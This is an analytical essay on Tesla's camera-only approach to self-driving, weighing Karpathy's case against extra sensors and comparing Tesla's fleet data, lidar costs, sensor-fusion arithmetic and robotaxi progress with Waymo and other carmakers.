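The routes and timing of Tesla's lidar drives hint at validation or mapping rather than training. A hundredth trip over the same bridge adds little variety to a training set, but repeated coverage is useful for checking the software before a launch or for making a map. Teslarati also reports that Tesla used lidar cars before releasing new versions of FSD, which would fit validation. This evidence is not conclusive, because Tesla might want extra training data from a city it is about to enter.

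News reports on these cars often sound more certain than the evidence allows. Drive Tesla Canada described the Plano cars as validation vehicles, used to confirm that the cameras perceive the street as accurately as lidar. Notebookcheck wrote that lidar helps Tesla map new regions and check accuracy. Tesla Oracle described the same cars in Austin as "mapping" and "validating". All three outlets inferred these purposes from photographs and videos, without a statement from Tesla.

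Mapping matters most to the claim that Tesla uses lidar only for training, because a robotaxi that drove with a lidar-made map would rely on lidar even without carrying a lidar sensor. Tesla said in 2021 that it used its street reconstructions for labelling and did not maintain them as maps for driving, but that was four years before the robotaxi service began. Karpathy's mention of mapping also doesn't settle whether robotaxis use such maps, because he described mapping as something done at training time.

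The robotaxis' limited service areas could reflect either a dependence on maps or cautious expansion. A better test would compare how the robotaxis drive on streets where Tesla's lidar cars have been with how they drive on similar streets where those cars have not. Outsiders can't do this without Tesla's records of where the lidar cars have driven.

### Whether Tesla uses lidar "only for training"

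Tesla doesn't put lidar on the cars it sells, but it has almost certainly used lidar on its own engineering cars. The evidence is Luminar's filing and the California plate on the Model Y photographed in Florida.

Tesla has probably used lidar for labelling, given Karpathy's account, the notes from 2021 and the patent. It is not known how much it did so or whether it still does. The evidence doesn't show that Tesla uses lidar only for labelling. Validation explains Musk's reply at least as well and many of the sightings better, and mapping can't be ruled out. It would be safer to say that Tesla uses lidar to develop its software and that its customers' cars drive without it.

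Tesla's use of lidar for training is easier to reconcile with Musk's attacks on the technology than headlines in 2024 suggested. When he called the sensors expensive and unnecessary in 2019, he was talking about what a self-driving car needs on board. In early 2021 he admitted to "talking smack" about lidar and said that SpaceX, his rocket company, had developed its own for the Dragon capsule, but he still maintained that driving on real roads required solving vision. Tesla's patent similarly describes lidar as too costly for a mass-market car but worth fitting to a few training vehicles.

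The claim that lidar is unnecessary is harder to defend if lidar measurements helped make the cameras good enough, because Tesla would then have needed lidar to build the system, even though the finished car can drive without it. Tesla has not published a comparison of its network trained with and without lidar data, which would show how much difference lidar made.

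## Hardware entropy: whether an extra sensor is worth its complexity

Tesla has fitted lidar to engineering cars but never to customers' cars. Andrej Karpathy gave the fullest explanation for leaving sensors off in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in late October 2022. He had left Tesla that July, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Former Autopilot Chief Gives Rare Interview* (2022).

Fridman asked whether removing radar and ultrasonic sensors made perception harder or easier. Karpathy thought this was slightly the wrong question. He said an extra sensor looks like an asset to an engineer who is only trying to improve a network, but it may be a liability to the whole product. His argument can be called hardware entropy, because he used "entropy" to mean the disorder that each added part brings to a car and the company that makes it.

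### Karpathy's premises

The argument has five premises:

1. A sensor costs more than its purchase price. Tesla has to find suppliers, stock replacements and maintain the part, and a shortage can stop the production line. Engineers have to write its firmware (the software inside the sensor), calibrate it and write code to fuse its data with the rest.
2. Sensors change over time. Different versions produce different data, which adds noise to everything built on that data.
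3. A team has limited attention. Time spent on radar is time not spent on cameras, which Karpathy considered the sensor that provides the most information about the world.
4. The benefit was small. Tesla compared driving with and without the sensor, and "the delta was not massive".
5. Vision is necessary, because roads are built for human eyes. It is also sufficient, because people drive by sight.

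Karpathy concluded that a company must be very sure it needs a sensor before adding one. A company could keep adding sensors forever, so it has to stop somewhere, and he would stop at cameras. He credited the underlying rule, "best part is no part", to Musk.

The first three premises show that a sensor is expensive, but they apply to cameras too, so the decision to leave a sensor out depends on the last two. If radar prevented a large share of serious crashes, supplier problems would be a poor reason to remove it.

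There is little evidence that the benefit is small. Karpathy gave no figures and did not say what Tesla had measured. He was answering a question about radar and ultrasonic sensors, so his remark doesn't show that Tesla made the same comparison with lidar. When Fridman turned to lidar, Karpathy said it basically doesn't offer extra information. Taken literally, that is wrong, because lidar can measure the distance to a pedestrian on a road too dark for a camera. He may have meant that lidar offers nothing extra that driving requires, but that repeats the sufficiency premise.

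The closest thing Tesla has to a published result is a claim from Karpathy's 2021 conference talk. According to Dynamically Typed, the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the earlier system that fused cameras with radar. Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects. But Tesla had also built a new vision network and a new dataset, so the improvement does not show what radar would have added to the new network.

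A small average difference can also mean a large difference in safety. Suppose a camera system misses 2 of every 10,000 dangerous obstacles, and adding radar reduces this to 1. Recall rises only from 99.98 to 99.99 percent, but the car misses half as many obstacles.

### What one new radar changes

Karpathy's example of entropy was a change in radar type. Suppose a carmaker's supplier stops making radar A, so new cars get radar B, which has a longer range and can measure height.

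Switching from radar A to radar B first affects the data. Every recording now needs a label for the radar type, which Karpathy described as an extra column in the database. The millions of existing recordings all come from radar A. Triggers that save a clip when the radar and camera readings differ need new settings, because radar B's readings differ from the cameras' in different places than radar A's did.

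Using a second type of radar makes training harder. A network trained with radar A may have learned that an echo from something stationary, with no clear object in the image, usually comes from a bridge. Radar B can separate bridges from objects on the road, so the same kind of echo from B is more likely to be a stopped car. A network that still treats such echoes as bridges will ignore real obstacles. Engineers can train a separate network for B or give one network the radar type as an input, but both approaches require new recordings, including some of rare situations.

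Adding a sensor that varies between cars multiplies the testing. If the cars on the road have two generations of camera and two of computer, in every combination, each software release has to work on four kinds of car. If those cars can also have radar A, radar B or no radar, it has to work on 12.

The cars with A also stay on the road for many years. If a workshop replaces a broken A with a B, it must recalibrate the sensor and make sure the car loads the right software. The mixture of old, unplugged and Tesla-made radars in Model S cars shows how versions accumulate even when a company is trying to remove them.

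Cameras and computers change between generations too. Templeton (2022), in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, noted that some owners of older Teslas had already received a new processor and new cameras. As Karpathy could reply, Tesla has to accept changes in its cameras but can avoid changes in radar. Radar would therefore add complexity, but of a kind Tesla already handles and can weigh against the benefit.

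Waymo has reduced its number of sensors but still uses cameras, lidar and radar. Electrek reported that Waymo's sixth-generation system has 42 percent fewer sensors in total, with 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars. Waymo (2026) attributes the smaller number of cameras partly to a new 17-megapixel image sensor. The company has also simplified its software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its old collection of specialised networks as impossible to maintain at scale and recommends fewer, larger ones. Waymo therefore shares much of Karpathy's concern about complexity but still calls using several kinds of sensor "indispensable".

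Karpathy also predicted that some of the companies using lidar would probably drop it, but four years later Waymo still uses it. Rivian, an American carmaker, sells to ordinary drivers as Tesla does and faces the production problems on Karpathy's list, but it plans to build its own lidar and radar as well as cameras, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe About Building a Car Company*.

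### Whether sight is sufficient

Musk has for years defended camera-only driving on the grounds that humans drive by sight. Contrary Research quotes him as writing in 2021 that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and silicon networks are the only way to reach a general solution to self-driving. In January 2025 he told investors that "humans drive without shooting lasers out of their eyes". Elluswamy's similar argument at a conference on 29 January 2026 drew an angry response online, according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* (2026). Blockchain News (2026) quotes him as calling self-driving "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem".

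Human drivers show that visible light carries enough information to drive about as well as people do. This doesn't prove Musk's claim that cameras are the only way, because one working method doesn't rule out others. It also doesn't show that today's cameras and neural networks can do what eyes and brains do.

Cameras may be the smaller problem. A person with normal eyesight can see details about a sixtieth of a degree across. Each pixel covers more than twice that angle in a camera that spreads 50 degrees over 1,280 pixels, but doubling the pixels in each direction brings the camera close to the eye. The eye is also this sharp only at the centre of its view, while eight cameras record every direction at once. But eyes cope well with scenes that have both bright light and deep shadow, and a driver can lower a sun visor or lean to look past a dirty patch of windscreen. Waymo says its newest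 cameras can pick out details in shadow while headlights shine straight into them, and that its vision system goes far beyond human sight. If so, better cameras can close much of this gap without lidar.

The difference between networks and brains is harder to measure. Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* (2025) warns that replacing an eye and brain with a colour camera and a fast computer is harder than it sounds. Templeton argued that computers are nowhere near as good as brains at interpreting what they see. He wrote that aircraft designers did not have to copy birds' flapping wings, and that machines can make up for weaker brains by using senses people lack. Karpathy himself was wary of the comparison. Earlier in the same interview, he called neural networks a "complicated alien artifact", produced by a very different process from the one that produced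 the brain. That caution weakens his later inference from human drivers to camera-only cars.

Even a perfect imitation of a human driver might not be good enough. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that people drive with just their eyes and considers cameras reasonable for driver assistance, or for roughly matching human performance. But he argues, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), that "weak sensing" makes safety level off too early for a car that must be much safer than a person. He describes reliability in nines, where going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes about ten times as much effort as going from 90 to 99. A method that improves quickly at first may therefore stall before it is good enough. The host of the Hacking Academia podcast, who has built vehicles with both cameras and lidar, also accepts that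 people drive by sight but notes that self-driving cars are supposed to exceed human abilities.

Dolgov supported his argument with recordings, including one of children chasing dogs across an unlit street, in which the lidar picture was clear and the camera picture nearly useless. These examples show that lidar can add information, but not how often that information prevents a crash or what the limits of cameras are. Dolgov also has a commercial interest in lidar, because his company sells rides in cars that use it.

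Tesla has met the same difficulty. Musk said that hard-to-see pets limit its robotaxis at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). A human driver might also miss a dark dog on a dark road. Elluswamy's claim that the problem is AI holds only if the image contains some trace of the dog. Otherwise the car needs more light, a more sensitive camera or another kind of sensor.

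### What to do when sensors disagree

Karpathy argued that radar's benefits were too small to justify its drawbacks. Musk goes further and claims that extra sensors make a car less safe. Teslarati reported that in August 2025 Uber's chief executive said he thought combining cameras, radar and lidar was the right solution. Musk replied that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention". If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" InsideEVs reported that he had asked much the same about radar in 2021 and answered that vision was more precise and Tesla should concentrate on it.

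Musk added that sensor contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) pointed out that Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with its employees as passengers. By February 2026, Waymo reported driverless operation on "an expanding network of freeways".

If the disagreement is about a distance, neither sensor has to win. Suppose a camera system and a radar each estimate the distance to the same car. Their estimates are x₁ and x₂, and the typical sizes of their errors (the standard deviations) are σ₁ and σ₂. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, meaning that one sensor's error reveals nothing about the other's. The software can combine the estimates as

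x = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂

where w is the weight given to the camera. The variance of the combined error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

σ² = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest when w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). Substituting that weight gives

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The right-hand side is larger than either of its terms, so σ is smaller than both σ₁ and σ₂. If the camera's typical error is 3 metres and the radar's is 4, the combined error is 2.4 metres. The camera gets a weight of 0.64, so if the camera measures 50 metres and the radar measures 60, the combined estimate is 53.6. A very poor sensor does no harm, because it gets almost no weight. If the radar's error were 30 metres instead, the combined error would be 2.99 metres.

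*Data fusion* (2021), a blog post replying to Karpathy and Musk, makes the same point that measurements should be weighed rather than dropped. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replied to Musk that the choice between two sensors isn't binary and that combining them reduces uncertainty.

The result depends on knowing the size of the errors. Suppose the software assumes that the radar's typical error is 4 metres when it is really 12. With the same weights as before, the combined error is

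√(0.64² × 3² + 0.36² × 12²) ≈ 4.7 metres

That is worse than the 3 metres from the camera alone, so extra sensors can make a system less accurate, as Musk claims. This could happen if a carmaker changed its radar without updating the fusion software, which connects Musk's argument to Karpathy's.

A radar can also give the distance to the wrong object. If the camera measures a car at 50 metres and the radar measures a bridge at 90, averaging the two gives the wrong distance for both. The software has to work out whether the measurements belong to the same object before it combines them.

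Jesse Levinson, co-founder of Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, agrees that more sensors bring more work and more noise. He told Templeton that both problems are solvable and worth the trouble, and that good fusion can keep contradictory data from being a drawback. Karpathy accepted fusion in some settings, saying in his 2021 talk that Tesla could do a much better job of "calmly fusing" sensor data offline, according to TechTalks.

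Musk's objection to radar was once limited to the radar available at the time. In May 2021 he told Electrek's editor in private messages that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar, because radar had begun to add more noise than signal. He also wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but claimed that no such radar existed. High-resolution radar has since become common on self-driving cars, including Waymo's.

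### Missed obstacles and false alarms

A disagreement is more serious when the sensors differ on whether an obstacle exists. If the radar detects one and the cameras don't, the car can't average two distances and has to either brake or keep going.

Suppose each sensor misses 1 percent of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of situations where the road is clear. If their mistakes are independent, the results depend on the braking rule.

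| Brake when | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the only sensor detects something | 1% | 1% |
| either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| at least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, the miss rates multiply, so it misses a hundredth as many obstacles, but the false-alarm rates roughly add up. Needless braking is unpleasant, and dangerous if another car is following closely. A company that can't reduce its radar's false alarms could reasonably remove the radar.

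False alarms can make a robotaxi's ride jerky, Levinson told PYMNTS in *Zoox CTO*, because the car can look at 300 things and conclude that one of them might hit it. If each object has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26 percent. Zoox still uses direct measurements as a safeguard. Levinson said in 2025, in CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on AI architecture*, that its cars measure the 3D structure of everything around them and have explicit software instructions not to run into things.

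*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes resolving disagreements between systems by using three and following the majority, which keeps both kinds of error low. If each system is wrong with probability p, and any two fail together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most 3cp². With p at 1 percent, this bound is 0.03 percent if c is 1 and 0.3 percent if c is 10.

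Fixed rules like these don't adjust for conditions. A better system would estimate how reliable each sensor is at that moment. In daylight, with the error rates above, a radar detection multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 99. The camera's failure to detect anything divides them by 99, so the two cancel out. At night, suppose the camera misses half of all obstacles. Its failure to detect anything now only halves the odds, so the two readings together multiply them by about 50. The car should therefore give the radar far more weight at night, even though the sensors disagree in the same way.

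### When sensors fail together

The 0.01 percent in the table assumes that one sensor is no more likely to miss an obstacle because the other has. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both sensors miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each sensor has a miss rate p of 1 percent and their errors are independent, both miss together 0.01 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises this joint miss rate to 0.11 percent. A correlation of 0.6 raises it to 0.6 percent, which is 60 times the independent rate and not much better than one sensor alone.

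Correlations that high do occur. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same image-recognition tasks, with different training data, designs and starting values. Even for the most varied networks, the errors had a correlation of about 0.6. Giving the networks different views of 3D digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation but not to zero. These were toy problems, so the numbers don't transfer to cars. The results are still a reason not to multiply miss rates as if errors were independent, especially for two networks using the same cameras and less so for a camera and a lidar.

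Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of averaging the sensors' distance estimates. If two sensors each have a typical error of 3 metres, their average has a typical error of 2.1 metres when the errors are independent and 2.7 metres when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average is still more accurate than either sensor alone, provided the estimates are weighted correctly.

Sensors on a car can fail together. Fog weakens both camera images and lidar echoes, and a fault in the shared clock or the fusion software affects every sensor that depends on it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, also list vibrations that shift sensors relative to one another, and combined faults such as misalignment in fog. They warn that fusion can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. That supports Karpathy's point about maintenance,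 because a car may keep driving with a failing sensor that nobody knows to repair.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that fusing cameras, radar and lidar into one description of the road gives overlapping views but not independence. It proposes two separate systems, such as one using cameras and one using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely. This gives more protection than a single fused system because both would have to fail at the same moment, but it requires more of the duplication that Karpathy wanted to avoid.

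Waymo (2024) calls redundancy essential for "safe backup functions", whereas Waymo's Dolgov said in 2026 that the sensors are "not backups to each other". He said separate networks process each sensor's data, and the system then fuses the results into one view of the world. However, he also showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove and used its other sensors to drive back to its depot, so those sensors did serve as backups. Sensors can both complement each other and serve as backups, but evidence that fusion makes distance estimates more accurate doesn't show that the car can cope after losing a sensor.

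### The comparison Tesla has not published

The arithmetic contradicts Musk's general claim that disagreement between sensors must make a car less safe. Karpathy's claim could still be right, because a sensor can improve accuracy and still not be worth its added complexity. Settling his dispute with his critics would require a measurement of the benefit, which Tesla has not released. Published research doesn't settle it either. Lidar depth at run time greatly improved the small camera network that Li and colleagues tested in 2022, but that result is weak evidence about Tesla's far larger network.

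A useful test would train two versions of the same network on the same drives, one with the extra sensor and one without. Engineers would have to put serious work into both, since comparing years of work on cameras with a few months on fusion would favour the cameras. They would need to report results separately for darkness, glare, rain and unusual obstacles, and to count missed obstacles and needless braking as well as average errors. Tesla's lidar-equipped cars could record the data.

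The test would have to be large. In the earlier example, a sensor cuts misses from 2 in 10,000 obstacles to 1. If the misses with and without the sensor were unrelated, each version would need about 120,000 obstacles for the difference to reach two standard deviations. Tesla could also measure entropy by training a network with one model of radar, running it with another, and recording how much worse it performs and how much work it takes to repair.

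## Fleet scale: what cheap sensors buy in cars and data

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Karpathy said the lidar debate had always confused him a little, because a fleet is "significantly more important" than lidar.

Cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit them to every car it makes, and its customers pay for the cars. Those customers drive in many places and kinds of weather, and occasionally encounter something very unusual. Tesla collects clips of such moments, labels them and trains its network on them. The argument is that a network trained on enough different streets should be able to drive on new ones without a detailed map of each city. If lidar made the cars too expensive to sell in millions, Tesla would have fewer cars collecting this data.

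### How often a fleet meets a rare event

Suppose a mattress slides off the lorry ahead once in every 10 million miles of driving. If N cars each drive m miles a year and an event happens r times per mile, the fleet should encounter it N × m × r times a year.

Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on its third-quarter results. Some of those cars have been scrapped, some are too old to have the right cameras, and some owners don't share data, so the table uses an assumed fleet of 5 million, each driven 12,000 miles a year. It compares them with 4,000 robotaxis, about as many as Waymo has, each driven 50,000 miles a year.

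| | 5 million private cars | 4,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 60 billion | 200 million |
| Event once per 10 million miles | 16 a day | one every 18 days |
| Time to meet that event 1,000 times | 2 months | 50 years |
| Event once per billion miles | 60 a year | one every 5 years |

The private fleet has 1,250 times as many cars as the robotaxi fleet and drives 300 times as many miles. The gap in miles is smaller because each robotaxi drives more hours a day. A company with a small fleet can stage rare events on a test track or simulate them, but only the ones someone has thought of.

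What Tesla can learn also depends on who is driving. When a person is driving, the car can record the event and the person's response. To find the software's own mistakes, Tesla needs miles that the software drove. Customers had driven more than six billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by October 2025, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. That is enough to encounter the mattress about 600 times.

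### What the arithmetic leaves out

Encountering an event helps Tesla only if it receives the clip. Cars upload a small selection of what they record, and the triggers that select clips will miss some of the events that matter. If they capture one mattress in a hundred, Tesla gets 60 clips a year instead of 6,000. A robotaxi company could copy full recordings from its cars at the depot and keep all 20 of its mattress clips. Tesla's lead would then shrink from 300-fold to threefold.

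Looser triggers catch more events but also collect more useless clips, which must be filtered out. If a trigger fired by mistake once every 1,000 miles, this fleet would produce 60 million useless clips a year. Even if the trigger caught every mattress, only one clip in 10,000 would contain one.

Extra data also helps less and less. In many learning problems, a network's error rate falls roughly in proportion to D^(−a), where D is the amount of data and a depends on the task. Having 300 times as much data cuts errors by a factor of 17 if a is 0.5, but only by a factor of 3 if a is 0.2. Nobody outside Tesla knows the value of a for its network, and it probably differs between common and rare situations.

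Karpathy doesn't attribute progress to data alone. In late 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that self-driving is a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. If failures fall with the square root of the amount of data (a = 0.5), each nine needs 100 times as much data as the one before. No fleet can keep supplying that, so much of the improvement has to come from better networks and better labels.

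Training data also can't show that the finished system is safe. If a type of crash happens r times per mile, the chance of driving M miles without one is e^(−rM), which falls to 5 percent when rM is about 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that such crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles without one. Miles driven with FSD (Supervised) can't count toward that total, because the human driver prevents some of the crashes. A major software update also weakens the evidence from earlier miles. The fleet helps Tesla find faults, but proving that few remain requires driverless miles, and Tesla has far fewer of those.

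### Driving without a detailed map

A detailed map for self-driving records lane lines, kerbs, signs and traffic lights to within a few centimetres. The car matches its sensor readings to the map to work out exactly where it is. The map then shows the lane layout beyond the next bend, or behind a lorry that blocks the car's view. If roadworks move a lane, the map is wrong until the company corrects it, so the car still has to detect the change.

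On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Karpathy called such maps "a huge dependency" for anyone who wants to drive everywhere. He said Tesla used maps with about the detail of Google Maps, which show that a fork is coming up but not where each lane line is. He objected to the more detailed maps, as he did to radar, because they take a team's attention away from vision.

The areas Waymo serves are tiny compared with the whole United States, but most of the country is land where few people would ever hail a taxi. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), a German blog post that passes on Bloomberg's estimates, lists twelve service areas with a combined size in September of at least 3,800 square kilometres, or about 1,500 square miles. Within a week in October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, about a sixth of the September total (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250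 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo presumably did the mapping beforehand, so the week doesn't show how long mapping takes, but maps are clearly not stopping the company from growing.

Tesla's robotaxis also stay inside set areas, so working without detailed maps hasn't yet allowed them to drive everywhere. The benefit is much clearer in customers' cars, whose owners expect the software to work wherever they drive. According to 苏, FSD (Supervised) is available in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 users have driven over 160 million kilometres with it. Those drivers can correct the car when it misjudges a junction, but an empty robotaxi has no driver to do this.

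### What lidar would cost

In 2022 Karpathy called lidar "extremely costly". The spinning lidars on the roofs of early self-driving cars had cost about $75,000 each. Prices have since fallen steeply, and in late 2024 the Chinese lidar maker Hesai announced that its ATX model for ordinary cars would sell for less than $200 in 2025.

Tesla made 1.76 million cars in the year to September 2026, based on the sum of the quarterly figures in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) and the third-quarter total from Tesla (2026). The table shows that number multiplied by several assumed prices for a set of extra sensors. It also shows each price as a cost per mile, assuming that a private car drives 180,000 miles (15 years at 12,000 miles a year) and a robotaxi drives 300,000 (six years at 50,000).

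| Extra sensors per car | Tesla's yearly bill | Per mile, private car | Per mile, robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.35 billion | 0.1 cents | 0.07 cents |
| $1,000 | $1.8 billion | 0.6 cents | 0.3 cents |
| $5,000 | $8.8 billion | 2.8 cents | 1.7 cents |
| $20,000 | $35 billion | 11 cents | 6.7 cents |

Tesla's operating profit over the same four quarters was about $3.5 billion. At $5,000 a car, the sensors would have cost more than twice that, unless customers paid extra. At $200, they would have cost a tenth of the profit. Wiring, cleaning, calibration and repairs would add to the cost, and one forward-facing lidar covers much less than Waymo's all-round sensors. Even so, the claim that lidar is too expensive for a mass-market car was reasonable in 2019 but is weak now, and a carmaker can have both a large fleet and lidar.

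Robotaxis can justify much more expensive equipment. In August 2026, Waymo opened its Ojai van, which carries its sixth-generation set of cameras, lidars and radars, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish the price of the van or its sensors. If the sensors cost $20,000, which is only an assumption, they add 6.7 cents a mile. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), so the sensors cost closer to 13 cents per mile with a passenger.

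A human driver costs far more than the sensors. At an average of 15 miles an hour, a taxi takes about 3,300 hours to cover 50,000 miles, so a driver earning $20 an hour would cost $67,000. Sensors costing $20,000 would pay for themselves if they let the company remove the driver four months sooner. The price of the whole vehicle matters more than the price of its sensors. If an Ojai cost $50,000 more than the $29,990 Cybercab, the difference would add another 17 cents a mile. That could determine which company makes money once both compete on fares.

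Karpathy similarly told Patel that Waymo had got an early start by packing so many sensors onto its cars, but that its service wasn't yet economical and Tesla's strategy was more scalable. He admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, so this is an informed guess rather than evidence about its costs.

### Where the two companies stand in late 2026

According to 苏, Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier, and over 75 percent of the new cars it delivered in North America came with one. Tesla's count includes people who paid for the software upfront. No other carmaker in this comparison has nearly as many people supervising and correcting one driving system.

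Driverless cars are harder to count. Kothari takes the size of Tesla's robotaxi fleet from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that uses public data and crowd-sourced reports. Waymo is secretive about its numbers, so the figure below is the sum of the minimums for the ten metropolitan areas where Herger gives a number. The count of Waymo's cities comes from *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and the number of rides comes from Hubbard.

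| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | over 1,300 (December) | at least 3,600 (September) |
| Cities | 8, plus the Bay Area with drivers (November) | 14 (September) |
| Total autonomous miles | 10 million (December) | over 200 million (August) |
| Weekly rides | not published | 357,000 in California alone (September) |

About 2,100 of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo was giving roughly 600,000 rides a week nationwide.

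Tesla's 10 million miles may not all be driverless. Kothari notes that the company didn't make clear whether the figure includes supervised trips. According to 苏, Tesla had reported only about 2 million driverless miles by the end of September. That total would have had to grow by almost 20 percent a week to reach 10 million by 2 December. This is possible, since Tesla claimed double-digit weekly growth, but it seems at least as likely that the 10 million includes supervised miles.

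Tesla is catching up fastest in Texas. By 17 November it had 1,507 driverless cars on the state's register, compared with Waymo's 1,321 (IT之家, 2026, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*). The Cybercab total reached 1,107 later that month, up from 773, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). A registered car may be parked until a launch. This also applies to Waymo, whose Texas registrations were more than double the roughly 500 cars that Bloomberg had estimated for its Texas cities in September.

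Kothari also points out that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis took less than 18 months. The comparison favors Tesla because it includes Waymo's early research but excludes the work Tesla did on self-driving for most of a decade before it carried a passenger. Still, Tesla already builds 1.76 million cars a year, so it can add robotaxis quickly once its software is ready.

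Tesla has several hundred times as much driving to learn from as Waymo, but it has fewer driverless cars in fewer cities. Tesla's fleet has not yet made up for Waymo's head start, Waymo's sensors or both. These figures can't show whether the head start or the sensors matter more, since the companies also differ in their maps, software and how cautious they are about removing the driver.

### Whether other companies dropped lidar

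The best support for Karpathy's prediction that other companies would drop lidar comes from Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker. Xpeng had promoted lidar on earlier models, but it launched the P7+ without lidar in November 2024 and then removed it from other cars. It kept radar and ultrasonic sensors, though, so it did not fully adopt Tesla's camera-only approach.

Volvo removed lidar from its 2026 models after its supplier, Luminar, ran into trouble. Volvo attributed the decision to supply chain risk, one of the drawbacks on Karpathy's list, and did not claim that cameras had made lidar unnecessary.

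Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, announced in 2024 that it would stop developing its own lidar. It still buys lidar from other companies for driverless vehicles, so the decision is weaker support for Karpathy than it may seem. The self-driving version of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van, which uses Mobileye's system, has nine lidars.

Other companies have chosen to add lidar. Rivian, which had sold cars without it for years, announced in December 2025 that it would put one in its R2 model. Wayve, a British company that trains end-to-end networks much as Tesla does, designs its software to work with different sets of sensors. The Nissan system that Wayve is helping to develop uses 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, which shows that end-to-end learning doesn't require a company to give up other sensors.

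When BYD, China's largest electric carmaker, introduced its God's Eye driver-assistance system in February 2025, the cheapest version had cameras and radar but no lidar, while the more capable versions had one lidar or three. The lidar maker Hesai shipped about half a million units in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

Karpathy's prediction was literally correct, since some companies did drop lidar, but it was wrong about where the industry was heading. He expected better cameras to make lidar not worth its price. That has happened for some cheaper cars, but lidar's price fell so far that many more carmakers could afford it.

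### The computers already in customers' cars

As part of its fleet argument, Tesla also promises that a software update will make cars already on the road driverless. It first made that promise in 2016, years before anyone knew how large the neural network would have to be.

Version 15 has about ten billion parameters, which take up about 10 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. The car issues a command every 27 milliseconds, so if it used every parameter each time, its computer would have to read about 370 gigabytes a second from memory. When Tesla presented the Hardware 3 chip in 2019, it gave the maximum as 68 gigabytes a second. A network that uses only some of its parameters at a time would need less, but Hardware 3 is still poorly suited to current software.

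Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for customers who had bought FSD. On an earnings call that October, a Tesla executive told them, "We will definitely take care of you guys," as Teslarati reported, and the company promised a "Lite" edition of version 14. Tesla began delivering it in the second quarter of 2026. Tesla says it distilled V14 Lite from the version for newer cars to suit the older computer and cameras. Distillation can't restore detail that a 1.2-megapixel camera never recorded. V14 Lite still requires a driver to supervise it.

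By October 2026, owners were still waiting to hear about a free upgrade. A shareholder's question about it ranked fifth by votes before Tesla's earnings call, but the company skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). On the call, Elluswamy said unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars with version 15, "somewhere around Q2 next year".

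Tesla hasn't published how many Hardware 3 owners bought the software or what a replacement would cost. Upgrading a million cars at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, more than half of the past year's operating profit, and new cameras would add to that. Lidar wouldn't have prevented the problem, because cars with lidar can also have outdated computers. But Waymo owns its cars and can retire the old ones as Ojais arrive, whereas Tesla promised its customers that the cars they bought would be enough for self-driving.

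## What happened without radar and ultrasonics, and in poor visibility

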